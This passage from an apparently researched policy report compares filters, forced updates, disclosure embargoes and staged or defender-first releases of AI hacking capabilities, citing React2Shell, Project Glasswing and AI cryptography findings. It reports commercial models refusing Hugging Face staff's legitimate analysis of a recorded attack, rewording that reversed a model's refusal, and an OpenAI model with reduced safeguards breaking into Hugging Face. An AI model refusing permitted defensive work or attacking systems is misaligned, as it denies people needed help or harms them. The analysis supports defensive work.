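Owners may also patch more slowly once they have a filter. They would have to patch five times more slowly, with a half-life of 150 days, before their total exposure was as high as without the filter. This wide margin disappears if someone finds a reliable way around the filter while most of the machines behind it are still unpatched.

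### Filters that came before the announcement

In late 2025 a developer found a flaw in a server component of React, a free toolkit for building web pages. The flaw, now known as React2Shell, let outsiders run code on a server without logging in. The React team disclosed it and released a patch on 3 December, four days after the developer reported it. During those four days, many providers put central defences in place, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. Vercel, a hosting company that maintains the affected web framework Next.js, coordinated much of the work.

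Cloudflare (2025) switched on blocking rules at 17:00 GMT on 2 December for all customers whose traffic passed through its filter, including those on free plans. It saw no attempts to use the flaw before the official announcement. A working public exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), the discoverer's page. If the number of unpatched servers halved every 30 days, about 3% of servers would have had the patch by then.

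Central operators responded similarly to two later emergencies. In July 2026, WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, fixed two flaws that let an outsider take over a site. Molteni, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cloudflare WAF protects WordPress applications from two high-severity vulnerabilities*, say that WordPress told Cloudflare in advance so that Cloudflare could prepare. For the PHP flaws in October, EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) gives the time the filter started.

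| Flaw | Central defence | Start (UTC) | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| React2Shell | Cloudflare filter | 2 December 2025, 17:00 | all sites routed through the filter |
| React2Shell | Vercel filter | before disclosure on 3 December | all sites hosted by Vercel |
| WordPress | Cloudflare filter | 17 July 2026, 17:03 | all sites routed through the filter |
| WordPress | Wordfence firewall | 17 July; 16 August for free users | sites with Wordfence installed |
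| PHP | Cloudflare filter | 21 October 2026, 03:02 | affected customers, by default |

The PHP rules took effect just under eleven hours before Cloudflare (2026) announced them. They check a server's replies as well as incoming requests, to keep exposed data from reaching an attacker. The rules were too late for anyone attacked on 17 October, when Amazon's decoy first recorded an attempt. For owners of PHP versions that no longer get official patches, a filter may be the only quick protection.

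In the Wordfence row, a business decision limited coverage. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that paying customers got the new rule on the day of the patch, while free users were due to get it 30 days later. If free users' sites were patched with a 30-day half-life, half of their total exposure would come before the rule arrived.

It is harder to say how many break-ins these filters prevented. Vercel's filter blocked over 6 million attempts in the weeks after disclosure, but that count leaves out attempts that got through. Vercel says in *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) that a second defence, on the computers that run customers' code, gave it data on what the filter missed. It judges the filter "extraordinarily effective", though it is assessing its own product. Elsewhere, the security company Palo Alto Networks had confirmed more than 60 affected organisations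 by mid-December. JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's incident response centre, describes a case in which several groups of attackers exploited the flaw within a short time.

### Updates the owner does not have to choose

Unlike a filter, a forced update removes the flaw itself. WordPress forced its July update onto affected sites, a step Molteni and colleagues associate with its highest severity class. Wordfence recorded heavy attacks, but in *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) it expects that the forced update had already protected most sites. This expectation is not based on a count, but it is plausible because the flaws affected only recent versions.

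If a forced update reached 80% of sites on the first day and the rest patched with a half-life of 30 days, coverage would reach 95% on day 60. That is 53 days sooner than with the filter in the earlier example. Forced updates can also raise the maximum coverage, since they reach sites that nobody maintains.

Forcing updates has two weaknesses as a general policy. First, it requires an update channel. WordPress has one built into its software, but PHP usually reaches a server through a hosting company or an operating system, so its developers cannot push a fix to everybody. Second, owners lose the chance to test updates before they are installed. That is reasonable for browsers and most phones, where automatic updates are already normal, but a hospital needs to control when its equipment restarts. WordPress forces updates only for the worst flaws, which limits how often an update can break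 something without warning.

Cloud providers can avoid the problem by repairing the systems they run. Vercel's *Security Bulletins* record that the company had applied a fix for a Linux kernel flaw by 1 November 2026. Companies that run their own Linux servers had to install such a fix themselves. When Next.js disclosed two critical flaws in August, Vercel (2026) told customers that applications hosted on its platform were protected and needed no action.

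Platform owners can also change defaults. After the React2Shell disclosure, Vercel refused new deployments of vulnerable versions, which stopped the number of exposed sites from growing. In October 2026, Vercel stopped trusting certificates from eMudhra, a company whose signing keys had been compromised. Most customers did not have to do anything, but programs that carried their own list of trusted companies had to be checked separately because the new default did not apply to them.

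### What filters miss

Attackers can evade a filter by changing the form of the attack it recognises. Vercel offered researchers $50,000 for each verified way around its React2Shell filter. The contest had 116 participants, and Vercel paid about $1 million for 20 techniques and released 20 updates to the filter in 48 hours. Because the filter was central, each update protected every site at once. Still, researchers found 20 ways around a filter built with the React team's help, which suggests that assuming a filter blocks 80% of attempts is not especially pessimistic. In its *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025), Vercel tells customers to upgrade regardless of what other protection they have.

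Making a filter stricter can block legitimate requests. Cloudflare's filter used to read only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's content, while Next.js accepts up to a megabyte by default. Cloudflare tried to raise its limit to a megabyte for all customers but found this impractical because its existing rules then blocked too many legitimate requests. Paying customers have to ask for the higher limit, which free customers already had.

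Attackers can exploit some flaws without sending a request that a filter can reliably recognise. For one set of flaws in React and Next.js, including some that let attackers corrupt cached web pages, Vercel deployed no new rules and said that only patching would fully help. Traffic between machines inside a network also doesn't pass through a filter at the network's edge, so such a filter could not have stopped NotPetya from moving between office computers with stolen passwords.

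Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) nevertheless repeats the company's argument that the architecture around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch. Cloudflare sells most of the architecture it describes. The argument is strongest in the first hours after disclosure, when hardly anyone has a patch. Over several months, patching provides most of the protection, as the table of the mixed example shows.

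### Switching off the faulty part

A configuration workaround uses a program's existing settings to switch off the feature that contains a flaw. In 2015, a flaw in Android's handling of media files affected almost a billion devices. Owners could block the worst attacks by turning off automatic downloads of media from messages.

Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues (2017), in *Talos*, looked for such a setting for 182 flaws in six programs and found workarounds for 25.2% of them. Many workarounds switched off far more than necessary. In the web server lighttpd, the only workaround for a flaw in one login method was to disable all of them.

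Huang and colleagues' system, Talos, creates workarounds automatically. Most programs contain code for handling errors, such as an unreadable file. Talos finds this code and adds a switch that makes the program report an error instead of running the faulty function. The user loses that function, but the rest of the program usually keeps working. In tests on five server programs, the workarounds neutralised all 11 real flaws tried. The researchers estimated that Talos could neutralise 75.1% of potential flaws. In 71.3% of those cases, the loss was about as small as with an ordinary workaround, so roughly 54% of potential flaws would have a tolerable workaround.

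Talos addresses the delay in writing patches, which averaged 52 days in the programs studied. Installation usually takes longer, and Talos does not shorten it if every administrator still has to disable the vulnerable function by hand. It would save much more time if the software's maker could disable the function remotely for everyone. Temporarily losing one function might be easier to accept than an untested patch, and this approach could also protect old software that nobody will patch.

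AI can now help write both patches and filter rules. In a joint OpenAI and Cloudflare service reported by City AM, models help write patches, but a person must approve every patch and filter rule before it takes effect. The service is open only to selected large customers, who are probably not the slowest to patch.

### AI providers as a chokepoint for attackers

Central control can also slow the attackers. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, every request passes through a point that the developer controls. The developer can check who its customers are, block requests for attack code and close accounts. Any new rule applies to all users at once.

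Training a model to refuse is not a sufficient safeguard. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary, *Cloudflare — Project Glasswing* (2026), Cloudflare tested Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing and found that it declined some requests, but that rewording the same task could reverse the result. Cloudflare concluded that models of this kind need additional safeguards before general release. Account checks are less sensitive to wording, but people can get around them by buying resold access.

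Checks by model providers work only while every sufficiently capable model has them, because attackers can choose which model they use. A provider with 90% of the market may stop very few determined attackers if the other 10% includes an equally capable model with no checks. Website filters don't have this weakness, because an attacker can't move a website out from behind its filter.

An open-weight release ends that condition, because the developer can no longer monitor or ban users. The companies that hosted GLM-5.3 did not block the Firefox experiment either. Safeguards at AI providers can therefore restrict access to a given level of hacking ability only for the few months until open-weight models catch up. That is still far longer than the head start a filter gives, and afterwards the safeguards still cover any abilities that only closed models have.

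### When the central point fails

CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and receives configuration updates from the company automatically, so CrowdStrike can respond to a new attack everywhere at once. In July 2024 it sent out a routine update that crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that this affected 8.5 million devices, roughly forty times as many as WannaCry infected. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

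A single decision was enough to send out the update, but repairing the damage often required a person at each machine. Crashed computers could not download a correction, so Microsoft released a tool that administrators could run from a USB stick (SecurityWeek, 2024). A centrally controlled endpoint defence can therefore fail as quickly as a defence at a central point, but take as long to recover as it takes to repair the machines individually.

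Cloudflare had a similar failure on 5 December 2025, while improving its React2Shell protection. Engineers were gradually raising the limit on how much of a request the filter reads when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. They switched the tool off through a system that updates the whole network within seconds. This triggered an old programming mistake, and sites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic stopped working (Cloudflare, 2025). Because the faulty code ran on Cloudflare's own servers, engineers could reverse the change centrally, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

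Averaged over all of Cloudflare's traffic, that is seven minutes of lost service. Most site owners would accept this in exchange for protection from a flaw that gives attackers control of their server. But the outage hit many businesses at once, and it was Cloudflare's second in three weeks. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes the earlier one, which lasted over two hours and was triggered by a change to a database's permissions.

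The usual compromise is a staged rollout, in which a change goes to a small group first and continues only if nothing breaks. Cloudflare was already releasing software this way, starting with its own employees and then free customers. After the two outages, it promised in *Code Orange* (2025) to do the same for configuration changes, and concluded that it rarely needs to update the whole network at once.

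If a rule goes to 1% of systems immediately, to 10% after an hour and to everyone after six hours, the average system waits five and a half hours. If CrowdStrike had used this schedule and noticed the crashes within the first hour, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The delay is trivial compared with a half-life of weeks. There would also have been time for it with the PHP flaws, since the filter was ready almost eleven hours before the announcement. The delay does more harm when attackers are already using a flaw, and the first stage does not catch faults that take days to appear.

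Staging limits mistakes, but operators still have a great deal of power. A filter has to read the traffic it protects, and a company that can block an attack on millions of sites within seconds can block any other traffic just as fast. Its customers may be unable to leave in an emergency. During the November outage, many could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had also failed. Central points also attract attackers. NotPetya's makers reached their victims through updates to one accounting program, and Vercel disclosed in 2026 that someone had gained unauthorised access to some of its internal systems.

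The largest operators also hear about flaws first. Talha Tariq, Vercel's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that the React2Shell response depended on personal contacts at companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that the industry needs a more lasting arrangement. Imm and Story (2026), in *Next.js Security Release and Our Next Patch Release*, describe one attempt, in which Next.js announces security releases in advance, roughly once a month, so that it can work with hosting companies to prepare filters. Any small host left out of that preparation learns the details at the same time as attackers.

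## What can vulnerability embargoes teach about releasing AI capabilities?

Cloudflare and Vercel could prepare filters before an announcement only because the people who knew about the flaw told them and nobody else. An **embargo** is an agreed period in which those who know of a flaw or capability keep it from the public. Software makers have decades of experience with embargoes, but only part of it applies to AI capabilities. An embargo on a flaw ends with a fix, but there is no single fix for an AI capability, and other developers usually reach it within months whatever the first one does.

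### From private report to publication

**Coordinated vulnerability disclosure** is the practice of telling the maker of a product about a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. The usual steps are:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and sets a deadline, commonly 90 days.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a fix and releases it.
3. The finder waits a little longer, often 30 days, while users install the fix.
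4. The finder publishes the technical details.

If the maker misses the deadline, the finder normally publishes anyway. Finders make this threat because makers used to ignore private reports. In the 1990s some frustrated finders immediately posted full details on public mailing lists, which made makers act faster but also helped attackers. Deadlines were a compromise between private reporting and immediate publication. In 2000 CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began publishing flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a patch existed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014 and added the 30 days for users in 2021.

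Public disclosure seems to make software makers patch flaws faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. By Project Zero's own count, makers took an average of about 80 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2018, and 52 days in 2021. Disclosure deadlines may not be the only cause of that drop, since many makers were also speeding up their releases in general.

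One of the two PHP flaws patched in October 2026 took longer to fix. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces its history to a 2024 audit. The developers could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software, and they knew of no way to use the flaw to take over a server, so work stalled and restarted for months. On 24 August 2026 the security company Wiz, which had used AI models in its search, reported working attacks. The patches came out 58 days later. Proof that the flaw was dangerous may have done as much to speed up the fix as the prospect of publication.

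### How long should the secret last?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who sets the deadline for publishing a flaw and a software maker who then decides when to patch it. Delay gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves, but most of the resulting losses fall on users. Since patching quickly also costs the maker money, a maker left alone patches later than would be best for everyone. The planner can shorten the deadline to hurry the maker, but if the maker misses it, publication exposes every user at once.

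A simplified version with invented cost curves makes the trade-off visible. Suppose that patching in t days costs K/t, that each day on which attackers know of an unpatched flaw costs users L, and that attackers have a small chance r of finding it on any day. The expected number of such days before the patch is then about r × t²/2, so

total cost = K/t + L × r × t²/2

which is lowest when

t³ = K / (L × r)

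A maker that bears only an eighth of users' losses acts as if L were an eighth as large, so it takes twice as long as would be best for everyone, such as 90 days instead of 45.

A 45-day deadline solves the problem if the maker would rather hurry than see the flaw published without a patch. If r is 0.05% a day, this maker will meet any deadline longer than about 19 days. Under a 10-day deadline, it would still finish the patch on day 19, so every attacker could read about the flaw for nine days before users had a patch.

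The more likely attackers are to find the flaw independently, the shorter the best delay. In this version, the delay is inversely proportional to the cube root of r, so making r eight times as large halves it, from 45 days to 22 or 23. Two studies from 2017 give different values for r. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, estimated that someone else finds 15% to 20% of flaws within a year, or about 0.05% a day. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND, put the figure at 5.7% a year for a private collection of exploits. The lower figure would lengthen the best delay only from 45 days to about 66. Both studies predate AI models that can search code. Such models have probably raised r a good deal, but nobody seems to have measured it recently.

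Arora, Telang and Xu also find that giving the maker more time does not always produce a better patch. In another version of their model, some users can protect themselves without the patch, so the planner can set a shorter deadline. This sometimes increases total harm because the remaining users face attackers sooner. A website behind a central filter is roughly like the users who can protect themselves, and a website without the filter is roughly like the remaining users.

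### Two embargoes with many members

The model includes only one maker, but many flaws affect dozens of makers, any of which might leak the secret. In an invented example where each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking in any week, five organisations keep a secret for twelve weeks 55% of the time, and twenty organisations only 9% of the time. Two well-documented embargoes lasted longer than would be expected at that leak rate, though both ended earlier than planned.

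The first concerned DNS, the system that translates a name such as a bank's web address into a computer's numerical address. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to make DNS servers accept false answers, which would let an attacker send the bank's customers to a fake site. Sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March to agree on a common fix, and the main makers of DNS software released it together on 8 July. The fix made servers' queries harder to guess without revealing exactly how the attack worked. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his conference talk on 6 August.

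The details stayed secret for 13 days. On 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien published a nearly correct guess at the flaw. The security company Matasano, where Kaminsky had briefed someone, then posted a full explanation by mistake. It soon deleted the post, but copies spread, and exploit code was public within two days. Kaminsky ran a website where people could test the DNS server they were using. In the first days after the patch, 86% of tests found a vulnerable server, and by 24 July the figure was 52%. Visitors to a test page aren't typical users, but the delay evidently allowed a lot of patching, and it was still too short.

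Spectre and Meltdown were harder to fix. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next, and attackers can use the traces these guesses leave to work out secrets in memory. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. Other researchers independently found both flaws over the following months. Repairs required changes to processors, operating systems and cloud services, so the companies extended the embargo beyond 90 days, to 9 January 2018.

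Secrecy held for about seven months and broke six days early, largely because Linux developers had to do part of the repair in public. Outsiders noticed them rushing through a major change with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer wrote on a public mailing list that AMD's chips did not allow a certain kind of memory access, a strong clue that other chips did. The technology site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel's processors on 2 January, and the companies published the next day.

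Intel had told some large customers about the flaws, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, according to the Wall Street Journal, but not the US government. CERT/CC, which would normally help coordinate such a response, learned of the flaws only when they were made public, and at first advised people to replace their processors. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD also had no advance notice. Telling few organisations probably helped keep the secret, but it meant that those left out could not begin responding until the day of publication.

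### Is a capability like a flaw?

An AI company that discovers its new model can hack has nobody to report that ability to. It can report individual flaws, as Anthropic has done thousands of times, and each report starts a separate embargo with its own maintainer and fix. But the model will also find unreported flaws, including some in code that developers haven't written yet, so there is no date when a patch makes the ability safe to publish.

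Deadlines are also much less effective for AI releases. A disclosure deadline works on a software maker because one organisation is responsible for the fix and looks bad if the fix is late. If an AI company announces that it will release a model in six months, no single organisation is responsible for preparing every hospital and water utility by then.

Even if everyone in the circle behaves well, the secret does not last. In the model above, r was a fraction of a percent a day, but for an AI capability, independent development within a year is close to certain, judging by the lags of a few months between closed and open-weight models. A capability spreads even if nobody announces it, so its developer can't postpone the spread the way the finder of a flaw can postpone publication.

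An AI capability is in one respect easier to hold back than a vulnerability. The DNS attack fitted into a blog post, so one careless employee could give it away. A model's weights fill a rack of guarded servers, and its developer can give selected defenders early access to the model without giving them a copy, which is impossible with a written exploit.

OpenAI tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. Fearing that people would use it for fake news and spam, OpenAI first published only a small version. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after announcing the model. By then two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published their own full-sized version, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

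In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. They also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone. The apparent lack of misuse could mean that the caution worked or that the fear was exaggerated, and the episode doesn't show which. It does show that others could replicate the model before its planned release, at a price a small company could pay.

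The GPT-2 debate borrowed heavily from computer security, where many people hold that openness favours defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns against assuming the same for AI research. It argues that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, how well each side can use the knowledge, whether a good defence is possible, and how easily that defence reaches those who need it. In software, the last two factors often favour defenders because the maker can write one patch and send copies to everyone at almost no cost.

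Many other weaknesses are hard to fix. If a model can imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, it exploits people's habit of trusting voices they know, which no update can patch. Publishing the method would help fraudsters at once, while the public learned slowly. Hacking ability falls somewhere in between. Defenders can patch the flaws a model finds, but fixes can spread slowly in software too, as with the machines described earlier. Shevlane and Dafoe's first condition, however, favours disclosure when attackers will have a capability within months regardless, because keeping defenders ignorant of it wastes time they could use to prepare.

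### When a rumour is enough

AI is also weakening embargoes on ordinary flaws. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw, found using Claude Fable, that let a specially written web address make cohttp return files outside the folder it was meant to serve.

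In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) reports telling his own AI agents only the general area of a bug. Claude Fable refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, found several related flaws, and his agent wrote an exploit for a test server in under a minute. He then posted a proposed fix publicly for review, which normally takes a few days. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that attempted the same attack.

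Those requests are weaker evidence than the agent's success. Automated scanners have tried this kind of trick on websites for many years, and Madhavapeddy doesn't say how often his site received such requests before. His proposed fix was also public code, so anyone watching had more than a rumour to work from. The test with his own agent is more direct evidence for the claim in his title, although he ran it on a small library with a familiar type of mistake. A hint that a browser contains "a memory problem" would narrow the search much less.

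He also cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws with their public descriptions but only one without them. A description contains more information than a rumour, but the gap shows how much the agent depended on knowing where to look. Current models need less help, so hints and secrecy are both less valuable.

The PHP embargo is a less clear test. According to the PHP Foundation's account, quoted by Willison (2026), the identification numbers of the two flaws began circulating without technical details on 20 October, two days before the planned release and 57 days after Wiz's report. The developers announced the release early and brought it forward by a day. In the confusion, Calif, another security company that had reported the flaws, mistakenly published a video of its attack, which the Foundation thinks helped others build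 exploits. The leak therefore disrupted the release schedule, but the attackers who followed had more information than the leaked numbers.

If hints are dangerous, even routine transparency should be reconsidered. Since July 2025 Project Zero has announced, about a week after each report, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires, so that companies that build on the product know a fix is coming. For flaws its models find, Anthropic publishes an identifier for each report but withholds the project's name and the type of flaw until there is a fix. The name alone is little help to an attacker if the program is huge, but it might be enough to find the flaw in a library as small as cohttp.

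Some maintainers are finding embargoes hard to run. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, roughly 240 times the old rate. About three quarters contained something worth looking at. Obtaining a public identification number for a vulnerability had taken two or three days but now took three to four weeks. Craig-Wood considered publishing each fix as soon as it was ready, because holding back a dozen for one release meant reconciling them all at the end.

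Madhavapeddy's proposals include the private development, continuous releases and filters mentioned earlier. He also wants maintainers of small projects to have models as good as the attackers'. He envies Google's ability to send small updates directly to Chrome users before the fix is widely visible. OCaml's developers can't do the same because they don't control the programs that use their code. In the disclosure model, adopting these proposals would mean accepting a much higher r, giving up on long secrecy and working instead to lower K, the cost of fixing quickly. But where users take months to install updates, a shorter embargo mostly changes who is exposed and when.

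### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the algorithms. It is unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, which would make this a case of independent rediscovery.

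Post-quantum cryptography uses mathematical problems that should resist even a quantum computer. The US standards agency published the first standards for it in 2024, and governments' deadlines for adopting them run to 2035 (Parekh, 2026, *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*). Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

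Here the replacement existed before anyone reported the weakness, which reverses the usual order. Nobody has to keep the weakness secret while a maker writes a patch, and officials can tell everyone to switch without explaining what is wrong. But the weakness has to stay secret until organisations have installed the replacement, which will take many of them years. The embargoes on DNS, Spectre and PHP all broke within eight months.

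Late installation also does lasting damage here, because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the encryption is broken. Patching a server protects it from new attempts to use the old flaw, but upgrading encryption doesn't protect messages already recorded. If the weaknesses allow decryption, every month of delay adds to what an attacker could eventually read.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been telling the US government about their progress since the summer. The secret held for months, but its release was less orderly. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on some post-quantum schemes. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate switch to post-quantum standards, while officials denied any immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending*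 (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes security experts struggling to judge the danger and cryptocurrency prices plunging. Because the details were withheld, outsiders could not tell whether the NSA was urging the switch as a precaution or in response to an emergency.

Like a rumour, the announcement itself gives rival laboratories a useful hint. Cryptographers already knew which older algorithms were worth attacking, but rivals now know that AI can find weaknesses in them, which may justify using far more computing power on the search.

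The government also asked the companies to stop this research, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, cites two unnamed people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. The NSA is also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first, though Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. VandeHei reports that one reason for the caution is a fear that China could steal the work.

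Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports caution in disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). The word "pause" can refer to either. People trust a cipher because capable opponents have tried for years to break it and failed, and she doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field's reputation. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026) reports that the security expert Christopher Soghoian makes a similar objection to the NSA's reported plans to restrict AI cryptography research, because foreign AI companies can carry on without restriction.

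A pause can prevent the theft of results that nobody has produced yet, but it doesn't stop others from discovering them independently. The sources in the Reuters report compared Anthropic's pause of almost two months with an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. That estimate probably understates the lead, since the American findings came from unreleased models. A more serious problem is that defenders stop learning during a pause. Governments are asking everyone to move to the post-quantum standards as fast as possible, and a long pause would mean that the strongest models test those standards less just as the world comes to depend on them.

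Giving the NSA the first look raises a different problem, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it failed to keep EternalBlue secret. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless thinks the government is right to decide who sees such findings and when. Goldwasser's distinction allows a narrower arrangement, in which the companies keep searching under tight security and report privately to both the NSA and the people who maintain the affected standards. That would preserve the testing, but some risk of theft would remain.

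## How much protection does early access for defenders buy?

AI companies can also offer a **defender-first window**, a period in which selected defenders can use a new model before it is generally available. Its value depends less on its length than on how quickly those defenders use the model to put working protections in place. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, companies fixed their own software quickly, but at least 60% of the open-source flaws reported by late May still had no known patch in November.

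### A race between a defender and an adversary

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models the early-access window as a race between one selected defender and one capable adversary, such as a foreign intelligence service. The defender receives the model on the first day but gains no protection until it has finished using the model to fix its systems. The adversary has to find a substitute, for instance by stealing a model, training one or waiting for an open-weight release. The window ends after τ years, when the developer releases the model to everyone.

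Both sides finish at random times. The defender deploys at a rate μ and the adversary finds a substitute at a rate λ. A rate of 2 a year means the task takes half a year on average. As with the patch half-life, each side's chance of finishing in the next week, if it hasn't already finished, stays the same however long it has been working.

To win at a given moment, the defender must finish then, while the adversary still has no substitute. The likelihood of finishing around time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the adversary is still searching is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the result over the whole window gives

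chance of winning = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction is the chance that the defender would finish first if there were no time limit. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose the defender needs two years on average (μ = 0.5), the adversary needs three months (λ = 4) and the window lasts one year. The defender's chance of winning is 0.11, and it would still be about 0.11 if the window never closed. Halving the defender's average time to one year raises the chance to 0.20. Commey's baseline uses illustrative values of μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 and a window of 1.72 years, which give a chance of about 0.72.

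The 72% chance is for one defender, and near-universal coverage is much less likely. If many defenders deploy at the baseline rate, half of those still unprotected finish every 101 days. They reach 95% coverage after 1.2 years, when the chance that the adversary still has no substitute is only 32%. They would reach 99% after 1.84 years, by which time the window has closed. The model leaves out faulty patches and selected defenders who let their access leak, so the real chances are probably lower.

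### When withholding helps attackers

Most defenders are not in the selected group, so while a developer withholds a model, they need a substitute just as adversaries do. Commey's other main result is that if adversaries find substitutes faster than these defenders, withholding gives adversaries more time with the capability. In his baseline, adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find one and defenders take 1.43. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance.

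Restrictions on AI models can hold back a defender. In July 2026, an OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the recorded attack, the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines.

Developers may still have reason not to release models at once. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, release mainly helps adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, release adds 3.7 times as much capability to the adversary as to the defender after a year. Release also helps opportunists, such as amateur criminals, who could not have stolen or trained a model and so gain almost the full benefit.

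To weigh these effects, Commey compares four policies by their benefits minus their harms, using 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. The table shows how often each policy ranks first, first with his reference ranges for the inputs and then with wider ones.

| Policy | Reference ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% | 23.7% |
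| Controlled access only | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but its share more than quadruples when the analyst considers more extreme inputs plausible. Winning 44% of combinations therefore does not give a policy a 44% chance of being right. Even within the reference ranges, controlled access wins 2.5% of cases where opportunists do little harm and 38.2% where they do a lot. Nearly a fifth of the defender-first window's wins are close to ties.

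The comparison is more useful for showing what a developer would have to measure. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long defenders take to test and install protection after getting access to a model. Two programmes that began in 2026 offer some evidence on that delay.

### Glasswing and Daybreak

The roughly 50 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in April 2026 included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of Claude Mythos Preview. Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

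In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, in more than 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3, which has the same kind of abilities, arrived within three months. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, at least a thousand times as many as it had admitted to the project.

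Anthropic has since widened access in stages. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that the successor model would scan code for business customers and would soon work inside other companies' security products. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that these users receive the model's results but cannot use the model directly. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to security professionals who pass its checks and moved the Glasswing partners into one of those tiers.

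OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, aimed for broader access from the start. In June, *Daybreak* (2026) argued that a few organisations should not monopolise the best defensive tools, and that the main difficulty was now fixing flaws. The programme offered most defenders a general model with fewer restrictions on security work, and offered verified specialists a more capable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Security companies could build the general model into their products, so their customers would benefit without needing their own access.

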